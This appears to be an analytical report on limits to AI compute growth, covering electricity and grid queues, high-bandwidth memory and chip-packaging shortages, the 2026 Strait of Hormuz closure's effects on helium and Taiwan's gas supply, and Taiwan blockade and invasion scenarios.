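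While turbine factories are full, however, a buyer who pays more for early delivery mostly takes someone else's place in the queue. On-site plants also need more generating capacity than their customers demand, because they must cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load without help from the grid. The IEA estimates that they need 30% to 70% extra, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of gas generation. Satellite tracking indicated that about a fifth of the US on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building.

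The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. In its Base Case, the world is adding about 20 GW of AI servers a year by then, excluding cooling. On-site gas could therefore power roughly one year's additions, which is a large contribution, but most new sites would still need the grid. Some developers are improvising in the meantime, including xAI, which installed eight converted jet engines to power a data centre in Mississippi.

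Flexible load makes better use of the existing grid. An operator must have enough plants and lines for the hour of highest demand, so part of that equipment stands idle for most of the year. A data centre that agrees to switch off in the hours when supply is tightest can connect with fewer upgrades. Senate Bill 6 already requires large new customers in Texas to accept disconnection in an emergency. A site that stopped for 50 hours a year would lose only 0.6% of its running time. Batteries could cover some of that, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

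The capacity that has come into service so far supports the relaxed view. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, the capacity of data centres built for AI more than tripled in the 18 months before the 2026 update, which is growth of at least 2.1-fold a year. With chips becoming 30% to 40% more efficient each year, that is enough power for compute to grow 2.7- to 2.9-fold a year, slightly more than the growth Epoch AI measures.

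Oracle said in September that six of the eight buildings had been delivered at its campus in Abilene, Texas, which is part of OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch AI estimates that these six have a capacity of 618 MW. It also estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, which Oracle has not confirmed. If they match the others, the campus now has about 820 MW, not far below the largest AI sites.

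These successes come from developers who found sites and ordered equipment before the queues grew this long, so they are a better guide to 2026 than to 2029. For the next year or so, chips look like the tighter limit. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy told Zeitlin that if Hinojosa spares permitted projects, anyone forecasting the Texas boom should worry more about chip supply. If memory becomes plentiful after 2027, power could become the limit just when the projects held up in 2026 were due to open.

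### Who gains when power is short

Owners of approved sites gain first, because an existing connection becomes more valuable when nobody else can get one. Galaxy has this advantage for 1.6 GW, but not for a third project that it submitted as already approved, because ERCOT put that project among those that must compete for capacity. Large cloud companies have the same advantage over newcomers because they reserved sites and equipment early.

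Companies that can supply their own electricity also gain. NRG, a power producer, plans 1.2 GW of new gas generation for a data centre in Texas, and ERCOT has provisionally included it in Batch Zero, according to BIC Magazine's *NRG’s 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT’s batch zero process* (2026). Chevron is building an off-grid power plant for Microsoft. But owning power stations is profitable only if customers can still build. In the days after Hinojosa's victory, shares in the Texas power producer Vistra fell 19%, about as much as those of the data-centre company CoreWeave. Investors evidently expected generators to lose customers under a moratorium, whereas a shortage of electricity would raise the price they could charge.

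Projects can also move abroad. The Middle East has almost 10 GW of data centres planned, roughly ten times its installed capacity, and the Gulf states have abundant gas and capital. But most of these projects are at an early stage, and the 2026 conflict has damaged energy facilities in the region.

China has more room on its grid than the United States. In the IEA's Base Case, data centres in the United States use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, and those in China about 175 TWh more. The US increase is nearly half of all growth in the country's electricity demand. China's extra terawatt of generating capacity, which Epoch AI noted in 2024, is more than twice the Texas queue, so its data centres need a much smaller share of new supply.

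China has ample electricity but is short of chips. It registered 42 clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips each in 2025, but its leaders, including the president, warned against overinvestment, and many data-centre projects fell through. The electricity helps China run less efficient chips, which use more power for the same work, but it cannot replace chips that China is unable to buy or make. A power shortage in the United States would therefore help China mainly by slowing American growth in compute. If American compute grew twofold a year instead of 2.6-fold and China's growth did not change, the ratio of Chinese to American compute would rise by 30% a year.

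## The packaging and memory shortages of 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies waited for chips as well as electricity. For most of that time, the chip shortage was in advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers expanded production of both every year, but demand grew faster.

### Why packaging and memory take so long to expand

HBM can feed a processor fast enough only if many short wires connect the two. CoWoS provides them by placing the logic dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring. Conventional packaging can't fit enough wires, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), so a designer without CoWoS capacity can't simply switch to it.

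Some of the specialised tools that packaging lines need took as long as eight months to arrive by October 2026, up from three to six, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Larger chips also use more packaging capacity. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its main generation of 2025, combine two large processor dies with eight HBM stacks and reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later.

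Memory capacity takes longer to expand. SK Hynix, one of the three HBM makers, said on its October 2026 earnings call that its existing plants were practically full and that a new one takes at least two years to build (이, *SK하이닉스, 'AI 고점론' 실적으로 깼다…2029년까지 메모리 '완판'*). HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in every phone and computer, so manufacturers can convert DRAM lines to HBM faster than they can build new plants.

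The next generations of HBM will use more manufacturing capacity per chip. Jaejoong Kim, who runs memory sales at Samsung, said that HBM4E and HBM5 will have larger dies and more metal layers, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Fewer large dies fit on a wafer, and each added layer adds processing work. SK Hynix expects the amount of DRAM available to buyers worldwide to grow only about 25% in 2027, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. HBM output can grow faster than that only if manufacturers shift capacity from other memory.

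### Output equals the smallest supply

A short formula shows how the scarcest input sets the number of AI chips. Let *L*, *P* and *M* be the supplies of logic wafers, packaging capacity and memory, and let *l*, *p* and *m* be the amounts that one chip needs. The number of chips is then

min(*L*/*l*, *P*/*p*, *M*/*m*).

A supply of 100 million gigabytes (GB) of HBM is enough for about 709,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which carry 141 GB each, but only about 347,000 of its B300 Blackwell chips, which carry 288 GB each. If packaging lines could handle 500,000 B300s and logic plants could supply a million, output would still be about 347,000. Adding 10% more packaging capacity would not increase output, while 10% more memory would add about 35,000 chips. Memory supply would have to rise by 44% before packaging became the limit.

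In practice, some of each input is wasted. When a package fails, the memory inside it is lost, so if 95% of packages work, 100 million GB of memory is enough for about 674,000 H200s.

Having fewer chips does not necessarily mean having less computing power. The B300 carries about twice as much memory as the H200 but is more than twice as fast in 8-bit operations, so 347,000 B300s have somewhat more computing power than 709,000 H200s with about the same total memory.

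### Packaging ran short first, then memory

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's memory and packaging capacity went to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, the four largest US designers of AI chips. It estimates each designer's chip production from sales and multiplies that by the memory and packaging each chip needs. It then shifts the result back by about two months, because chips use that capacity about two months before they ship.

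| Share of world supply used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM (by value) | 64% | 85% | 97% |

In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, so packaging limited how many AI chips could be made. The shortage eased as TSMC added capacity. Over the same months, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer because the designers were moving to chips that carry far more of it, and by the end of 2025 almost none was left for other buyers.

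These quarterly figures are rough because TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and Epoch AI warns that two of the most important estimates, for packaging in early 2025 and memory in late 2025, are sensitive to its assumptions about timing and inventories. The overall sequence is more certain, because TSMC's chief executive repeatedly said CoWoS was sold out through 2025, and SK Hynix and Micron sold all the HBM they could make that year.

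Logic wafers were a less strict limit than HBM and CoWoS. The four designers used only about a tenth of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2025, and much of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking chips. AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. HBM and CoWoS had few customers outside AI to outbid, so growth in their supply had to come from new capacity.

Epoch AI found in one analysis that the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, while its explorer gives 87% for the year and 80% to 85% for the months after the shortage eased. The shares differ mostly because they count different months of supply. The analysis compares the year's chips with supply from roughly November 2024 to November 2025, or about 600,000 wafers. The explorer works by calendar quarter, and its figures imply about 640,000 wafers for 2025. For example, 540,000 wafers is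 90% of the first total but 84% of the second.

The same thing happens with logic, where the analysis gives 12% and the explorer 10% to 11%. The analysis assumes that logic dies leave the plant 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and the explorer assumes 10 weeks. With the longer lag, the analysis compares the chips of 2025 with wafer output from an earlier period, when the world made about 3.2 to 3.5 million leading-edge wafers, below the 3.8 million made in calendar 2025. The two methods also treat inventories differently, which may explain the rest of the gap.

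Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The ranges are 48% to 56% and 60% to 67% when only uncertainty in memory prices is included, so the rise is probably real. The four designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

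### Sold out in late 2026

By late October 2026 the memory makers had sold much of their output for years ahead. Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027 and customers were asking for more, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). SK Hynix described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. That claim includes volumes still under negotiation, and signed contracts cover a little over half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

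SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by more than 25% in the third quarter, and the company kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that the average price of HBM will rise another 121% in 2027, according to *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить* (2026). Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the extreme ultraviolet machines from ASML. Such offers help a manufacturer that is short of cash or afraid of overbuilding, but they can't much shorten the two years needed to build a plant.

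SK Hynix also said that customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. If available memory lets the world's stock of AI chips grow 2.6-fold in a year, deliveries twice as large would make it grow 4.2-fold. The stock would then end the year 38% below what buyers wanted, assuming that every request was real and every missing gigabyte meant a missing chip. The true shortfall is probably smaller, because buyers in a shortage have reason to ask several suppliers for the same chips, much as developers in Texas file several requests for one data centre.

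Nvidia has responded by testing chips with less memory. In August 2026 it was trying lower-memory versions of Rubin Ultra, a more powerful variant of its next generation of chips, according to Li (2026), *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* described one with only 192 GB. A month later, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that Nvidia was moving from stacks of twelve memory dies to stacks of eight. The trade paper DigiTimes has since reported that most Rubin products will probably keep twelve.

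TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reported that Nvidia had lowered Rubin's published memory speed by 13% and the published memory capacity of its eight-chip server from 2.3 to 2 terabytes. Nvidia gave no reason.

SK Hynix told investors that customers can use shorter stacks to build more AI chips from limited memory. With 192 GB per chip instead of 288 GB, the 100 million GB in the example above would equip about 521,000 chips, 50% more. The memory each chip needs, *m* in the formula, is therefore partly the designer's choice. But each chip would hold a smaller part of a large model, so customers might need more chips for the same job.

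Logic wafers are now scarce too. Rubin and other new AI chips use 3-nanometre processes, where they compete with phone processors. In 2025 Apple alone probably used more wafers of that class than Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS lines were all short of capacity by September 2026. TSMC is reportedly considering price rises of 5% to 10% for advanced wafers in 2027, and customers who want more than their allocation could pay up to 25% more. AI companies can probably afford that, but outbidding phone makers gets harder as AI takes a larger share of the wafers and leaves fewer to bid for.

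Packaging also remains tight, with CoWoS prices reportedly due to rise by 10% to 20%. Reports differ on how much TSMC can package. Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates of over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs*, citing Taiwan's *China Times*, gives over 130,000 and 200,000. If these are year-end levels and TSMC expands steadily, both sets of figures average about 165,000 wafers a month over 2027. DIGITIMES forecasts demand for about 180,000, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Packaging supply would then fall somewhat short of demand for most of 2027 and could catch up near the end of the year. Some orders for server processors are already going to other packaging companies.

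### When the shortage might end

Forecasts of when the memory shortage will ease range from 2028 to after 2030. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the memory bottleneck to last through 2027. Samsung now expects a tight market through 2028, and SK Hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030.

The construction schedule makes relief before 2028 unlikely. SK Hynix will bring its newest HBM plant, M15X, to full capacity by the end of 2026, and the first phase of its large complex at Yongin will be fully operating in 2027. Another plant, costing $13 billion, will not start until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. Output may also grow more slowly than the number of plants. According to 董, SK Hynix told analysts that complex products such as HBM need more production resources and that finer processes bring smaller and smaller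 gains in output.

Both companies have an incentive to make the shortage look long, because expectations of one support their share prices and encourage customers to sign contracts. Even so, SK Hynix's shares were still down by just over half from their mid-year peak because investors feared that AI spending would slow (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's exports could fall by up to $100 billion from earlier forecasts if the large US technology companies cut back.

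SK Hynix is also building the frames of new plants ahead of schedule, but it will open their clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. This caution is reasonable because memory makers have expanded during many past booms, after which prices collapsed. It also means that manufacturers may not build enough to end the shortage quickly.

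The memory shortage could end because new plants open, which would let compute grow faster, or because AI investment falls, which would leave spare memory on the market while compute grew more slowly. A forecast that gives only the year when memory becomes plentiful doesn't show whether compute will grow faster or more slowly.

SK Hynix's finance chief also expects the power capacity secured by large cloud companies to more than double in 2027. If he is right, memory will probably remain a tighter limit than electricity that year. This is consistent with the ceiling of 25 GW of AI servers a year that Spencer and Singh cite.

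### Who got the supply

Buyers who committed money early got the most. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM, by value, rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025. Its purchases nearly tripled, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while all other buyers' purchases rose from about $9.6 billion to $10.7 billion. Nvidia told investors that it was ordering ahead to secure parts with long lead times, and in January 2026 it held $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI assumes that HBM made up about half of the raw materials meant for AI chips.

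Memory makers have since formalized early commitments through long-term contracts. SK Hynix has signed with 14 large customers, usually for five years, and takes deposits to turn their plans into real orders. Samsung has 10 such contracts, is negotiating 10 more, and wants long-term contracts to cover 60% to 70% of its capacity by 2030. CNews reports that the contracts already cover that share, but *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* (권, 2026) and Khaleej Times both describe it as the 2030 target.

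A small AI chip company is at a disadvantage in this system. It may be unable to pay a deposit on five years of memory, and it must compete for whatever memory is not already under contract. In the last quarter of 2025, only about 3% of the world's HBM went to buyers other than the four large designers, and part of that 3% may be estimation error.

Nvidia's lead over the other large designers is less secure in packaging. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). DIGITIMES expects Broadcom and MediaTek, which work with Google on its chips, to need a combined 393,000 wafers in 2027, about the same as Nvidia's increase that year.

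Memory companies earn more from data-centre customers and have moved DRAM lines to HBM, so makers of phones, PCs and game consoles have received less memory and paid more for it. Samsung expects phone shipments worldwide to fall by more than 10% in 2026. In the third quarter, its chip division earned 106.5 trillion won ($80 billion), while its phone and network businesses lost 0.6 trillion won because of rising costs (Mathur, 2026, *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns*). Some phone and car companies are now signing long-term contracts too, which would leave less memory for AI companies to bid away from them later.

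China lost its HBM supply because the United States restricted sales to Chinese customers in December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled before the rule took effect. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks to China that month. At 16 GB each, those stacks held about 112 million GB. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip uses four stacks, so the shipment could equip up to 1.75 million chips.

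US designers bought much of the HBM that China could no longer buy. The HBM market shrank from about $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, but purchases by the four large designers rose from about $4.8 billion to $5.5 billion. Everyone else's share fell from 36% to 15%. Once the stockpile runs out, China's chip designers will depend on HBM made in China or obtained despite the controls. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are reportedly seeking contracts with the Korean manufacturers for ordinary server memory, in some cases through 2035.

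Export rules also tied up memory in Nvidia's inventory. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China once the US government allowed it. Those chips contained almost 100 million GB of HBM, enough for about 343,000 B300s.

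## The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026 a war cut off some of the supplies that chip plants use, a different problem from the memory and packaging shortages. The Strait of Hormuz, a channel 34 kilometres wide between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war it carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas (LNG), as well as Qatar's helium, which chip plants in Asia use. Hardly any AI chips pass through the strait, so the closure could affect computing capacity only through helium, fuel, energy prices and the data centres in the Gulf.

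### How far the strait closed

The United States and Israel began an air war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran attacked merchant ships and declared the strait closed on 4 March, and tanker traffic fell almost to zero. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but Iran kept its restrictions, and the US Navy started a blockade of Iranian ports five days later. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June to end both blockades. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the United States resumed its blockade on 14 July.

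By early December the strait was partly open, with ships crossing under US protection along a southern route near Oman. Iran treats any ship that crosses without its permission as a target. The International Maritime Organization had counted 151 incidents across the region and 26 dead seafarers by 3 December, according to Shafaq News' *Hormuz shipping attacks exceed 150*. October was the worst month, with at least 37 vessels targeted.

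The degree of closure depends on whether one counts ships, oil or gas. The ship figures below come from Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) and International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*; the oil figures come from Schuler's *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (2026); and the gas figure comes from Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026).

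| Traffic or exports | Latest figure | Share of pre-war level |
|---|---|---|
| Ships crossing with US assistance | 32 a day, late November | 23% |
| Ships visible by their transponders | 5.4 a day, late November | 6% |
| Crude oil from the Gulf | 15 million barrels a day, October | 82% |
| Refined products and liquefied petroleum gas | October | about half |
| LNG from Qatar | 1.6 million tonnes, September | under 25% |

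Oil exports recovered much more than ship traffic because a supertanker holds about 2 million barrels, so eight a day can move 16 million. Some oil also leaves by pipeline. LNG has neither advantage. Qatar has no other route to sea, and EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) notes that transfers between ships, which crude exporters rely on, can't handle anything near Qatar's normal LNG volumes. In March, Iranian missiles wrecked two production lines, with 17% of the country's export capacity, at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex. Repairs will take three to five years.

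### What people feared in March

The strongest warnings concerned Taiwan's electricity. The blogger philippinelli (2026) wrote in *Cold Calculations* in late March that the closure had cut off nearly a third of Taiwan's LNG supply, that gas generated about half of the island's power, and that TSMC alone used over 10% of that power. Taiwan had only 11 days of gas in reserve. The blogger argued that a disruption of more than two weeks would force the government to ration industrial power and TSMC to cut its most advanced production.

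Helium was the other worry, and its spot price more than doubled early in the war. In a late-March *Barron's* article carried by the Indian newspaper Mint, the fund manager Tiffany Hsiao expected Taiwan's chip companies to cope for a short while, possibly through the summer, by paying more and perhaps delaying chips for phones and computers.

Some analysts disagreed at the time. In *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, a 31 March note for the research firm TechInsights, Hutcheson (2026) predicted that the loss of Qatari helium would probably have little effect on chip sales, because the industry's purchasing managers had always reacted quickly to such problems.

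### Helium

Helium is a by-product of natural gas. Chip plants use it to carry heat away from wafers and to flush out equipment, and no substitute works as well. Qatar made about a third of the world's supply, and Taiwan depended on Qatar more than any other large buyer did. According to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026), Taiwan got nearly 88% of its imports of rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

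Chip production continued despite the closure. On 16 April, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that the company had safety stock and several suppliers in different regions, and that it expected no near-term effect on its operations (ARY News, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'*, 2026). In June TSMC still expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported none, according to Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer of less advanced chips, put the cost at about half a percentage point of profit margin per quarter, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2026).

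This is partly because chipmakers use a fifth to a quarter of the world's helium. Without the 33% that Qatar produces, the remaining supply is still about three times what they need, so they only have to outbid other users. They can do that easily because helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip. Stocks also helped. An analyst at the rating agency Moody's told Petroni and Orru that underground storage caverns held more than a year of the chip industry's consumption.

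Other helium users faced shortages. A University of Chicago laboratory that uses helium to cool its magnets told CBS News that its supplier would deliver only half of what the laboratory had used the year before (*Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*).

Most of the substitute supply came from the United States, which by July had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reported in October that US exports rose 70% after the war began and that most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming. Taiwan has therefore replaced one concentrated source with another, although the new supply does not have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

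The helium supply could still tighten. Russia has restricted exports since April, and China imposed a temporary export ban on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risk to pass quickly. Spot prices had tripled by October. Drawing on helium stored in caverns worked well for a nine-month closure, but Ras Laffan may need at least three years to return to full operation, and stocks used in 2026 will not be available in 2028.

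### Gas for Taiwan's power stations

Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel by sea. Its gas stock would last 11 days if no LNG ships arrived, but in March about two-thirds of the usual supply was still arriving. The stock had to cover only the missing third, so it would last about 33 days even without replacement cargoes. Tankers that had left Qatar before the war also kept arriving for about two weeks. Taiwan therefore had until roughly mid-April to find other gas, much longer than the blog's two weeks.

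That gave Taiwan enough time to find other supplies. By TSMC's April earnings call, the government had secured LNG through at least May, according to Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication. Infobae's *Taiwán afirma que su suministro de gas y petróleo está "asegurado"* (2026) reported in October that the state oil and gas company, CPC, said supplies were secure until the end of 2026 and that it had already planned its purchases for the first quarter of 2027. CPC bought more from the Americas, West Africa and the Asia-Pacific. UA.News' *US share of Taiwan's LNG imports to exceed 20% in 2026* (2026) cites a minister's forecast that the American share would double from 10% in 2025. Those ten percentage points would replace roughly a third of the lost Qatari gas, so Taiwan had to cover the rest by buying gas elsewhere or burning less. Taiwan also had at least three months of oil in storage, but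 its idle coal plants were more useful for electricity. About 40% of its coal-fired capacity is normally idle, and in March it was restarting some of these plants with coal from Indonesia and Australia.

The closure lasted longer than CPC had hoped. In June the company expected Qatari gas to reach Taiwan from early September if the strait reopened (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). The truce collapsed two weeks after that article appeared, and Qatar has since extended into early December the notices that excuse it from deliveries.

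Taiwan maintained its energy supply at a financial cost. Asian LNG prices had nearly tripled from their pre-war level by late September, yet the state company CPC raised the gas price for power generators by only 5.83% that month and left it unchanged for households and industry (Focus Taiwan's *Natural gas prices to consumers, industry to remain unchanged* (2026)). CPC absorbed much of the difference, and its losses could reach NT$127.6 billion (about $3.9 billion) by the end of the year without government help, according to UA.News' *Taiwan warns of difficulties curbing energy prices without budget*. The cabinet has proposed a rescue, but opposition parties hold a parliamentary majority and are reluctant to approve it. The budget minister warned that without the rescue, CPC could find it harder to borrow and to buy crude oil.

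Rich buyers can outbid others for gas as well as for helium. American LNG exports rose by about 15 million tonnes, or 14%, in 2026, which is less than a fifth of Qatar's annual capacity before the war. Taiwan got its gas partly because other importers bought less.

### Whether chip output fell

TSMC's revenue shows no sign of a loss. In April, the second month after the closure, it was 1.1% lower than in March but 17.5% higher than a year earlier (TSMC, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, 30% more than in the first quarter and above the company's forecast of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion (Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in that quarter, which TSMC attributed mainly to starting up its 2-nanometre process.

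Revenue is an imperfect measure of output, because prices rose and TSMC sold more of its most expensive wafers. A production loss of one or two per cent might not show in these figures, but a large one almost certainly would, since customers were waiting for every advanced wafer TSMC could make, so any lost production would have meant lost sales. TechInsights also found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production after ten weeks.

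Even if the March warnings had come true, the loss of computing capacity might have been modest. If power rationing had cut Taiwan's AI chip output by a fifth for three months, the loss would have been 5% of a year's output. With total capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, the world would have ended the year with about 3% less than planned.

### Energy costs and data centres in the Gulf

Higher energy prices could slow AI by raising the cost of running chips. To estimate an upper limit, suppose that a one-gigawatt data centre gets all of the 8.76 TWh it uses in a year from plants burning imported LNG, that each megawatt-hour takes 7 million British thermal units of gas, and that the gas price triples from $10 to $30 per million units. In this extreme case, power would cost $140 more per megawatt-hour, or about $1.2 billion more a year. The site's capital cost of $40 billion to $50 billion, spread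 over five years, is $8 billion to $10 billion a year, so the increase would equal 12% to 15% of the yearly capital cost.

Few operators face this. Most of the largest AI sites are in the United States, where power plants burn domestic gas and the capacity of liquefaction terminals limits how much of that gas can reach the world market. Diesel in Europe costs 77% more than before the war, but data centres use it mainly in backup generators that seldom run. Demand for chips did not weaken either. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose 22% between the second and third quarters.

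Data centres in the Gulf were more exposed, because the war could destroy existing ones as well as delay new ones. But the Middle East had only about one gigawatt of data centres, so shutting all of them would have cut the world's data-centre capacity by about 2%.

Delays to the region's planned 10 GW could matter more in later years. Chips can arrive by air, but transformers and turbines have to come by ship. Saudi Arabia's Red Sea ports offered a way round Hormuz until the Bab el-Mandeb strait, at the sea's southern end, was blockaded too. Governments in the region have less to spend, and the International Monetary Fund expects Qatar's economy to shrink by 8.6% in 2026. Chips meant for a delayed site can go to another country, so while chips remain a tighter limit than power, delays in the Gulf mostly affect where the world's compute is located and have much less effect on the total.

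### What carries over to Taiwan

When the strait closed, the IEA's member countries released 400 million barrels of oil, equal to about 20 days of normal flow through Hormuz, and they plan to make another 71 million available by the end of February 2027. Mint pointed out in March that no such reserve exists for chips. The nearest equivalents are manufacturers' inventories, such as Nvidia's unsold H200s. A government could buy a reserve, but the chips would quickly become outdated. With deliveries growing 2.6-fold a year, a stockpile equal to one year's deliveries would cover less than five months of deliveries a year later. Unlike oil, though, chips can be used repeatedly.

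The closure also cut off inputs that other countries could supply. TSMC needed only a fraction of the world's helium and gas, and could pay almost any price for it. If TSMC's plants stopped, even the richest customers would find few leading-edge chips to buy elsewhere. TSMC's calm in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how the industry would cope if chip fabrication halted.

Two features of the closure do apply to a Taiwan conflict. First, the closure lasted far longer than the parties expected in June, and the strait never returned cleanly from closed to open, so a scenario in which a shipping crisis ends on a single date is probably too simple. Second, the damage at Ras Laffan will outlast any reopening by years, as damage to a chip plant would.

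Taiwan's fuel reserves would matter more in a blockade of the island. CPC replaced Qatari gas because Taiwan's ports stayed open and ships could bring gas from elsewhere. If a blockade stopped all LNG tankers, the stored gas that could have covered the loss of Qatari supply for about 33 days would run out in 11, unless the government cut gas use.

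## Taiwan quarantine, blockade or invasion in war games and economic models

A Chinese move against Taiwan would threaten the chip plants themselves, which kept working throughout the Hormuz closure. Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that Taiwan has 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), a war-game study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts TSMC's share of all advanced chips at more than 90%. The CSIS figure refers mainly to the 3-nanometre class, while Bloomberg's uses 2024 capacity data and probably covers a wider range of processes, including some that Samsung and Intel run elsewhere. The CSIS figure is closer for AI chips, nearly all of which TSMC makes.

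### What each kind of coercion does to chips

In a quarantine, China's coast guard inspects traffic to and from Taiwan or orders it to stop at a Chinese port first. As long as carriers comply, fuel and materials keep arriving and the chip plants keep running, but chips leave only with Beijing's consent. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war. He added that China could justify one by alleging breaches of Chinese law on making or exporting chips. China could then hold up AI chips bound for American buyers while letting through phone chips for Chinese factories.

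A quarantine that everyone obeys could continue indefinitely, because no supplies would run out. Beijing could tighten and loosen it for years. The chip plants might not stop at all, but a particular buyer would go without chips for as long as Beijing withheld permission.

In a blockade, warships, submarines and aircraft close the sea lanes, and perhaps the airspace. Air access matters more for chips than sea access. Cancian notes that chipmaking materials are neither heavy nor bulky, so production could continue if the plants had priority for power and water and aircraft could still fly chips out and hazardous chemicals and gases in. Without flights, both exports and inputs stop. Production of AI chips might stop before that of other chips, because they also need high-bandwidth memory from South Korea.

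There is little evidence on how long a blockade would last. Bloomberg Economics models a one-year blockade only to make its scenarios comparable, and expects that in reality someone would break the blockade or China would lift it much sooner. Past blockades have varied widely in length. The US naval cordon around Cuba in 1962 lasted a month, and the siege of Malta in the Second World War lasted from 1940 to 1943.

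An invasion could leave Taiwan's chip plants damaged, unable to operate or under Chinese control. Many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its economic centres, so even precise strikes might hit the plants. Cyberattacks or cut cables could interrupt their utilities, and engineers may not want to work under siege. Bloomberg Economics thinks a few months of fighting is plausible, because the fighting would be intense and weapons stocks are limited, especially on the American side. For AI computing capacity, the length of the fighting matters much less than the state of the plants afterwards.

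### The 2025 blockade games

CSIS ran 26 games of a blockade that begins in 2028. In 21 of them, its staff fixed how far each side could escalate and played through 20 weeks, one week at a time. In the other five, outside experts, including retired generals and admirals, chose their own level of escalation and played three to five weeks.

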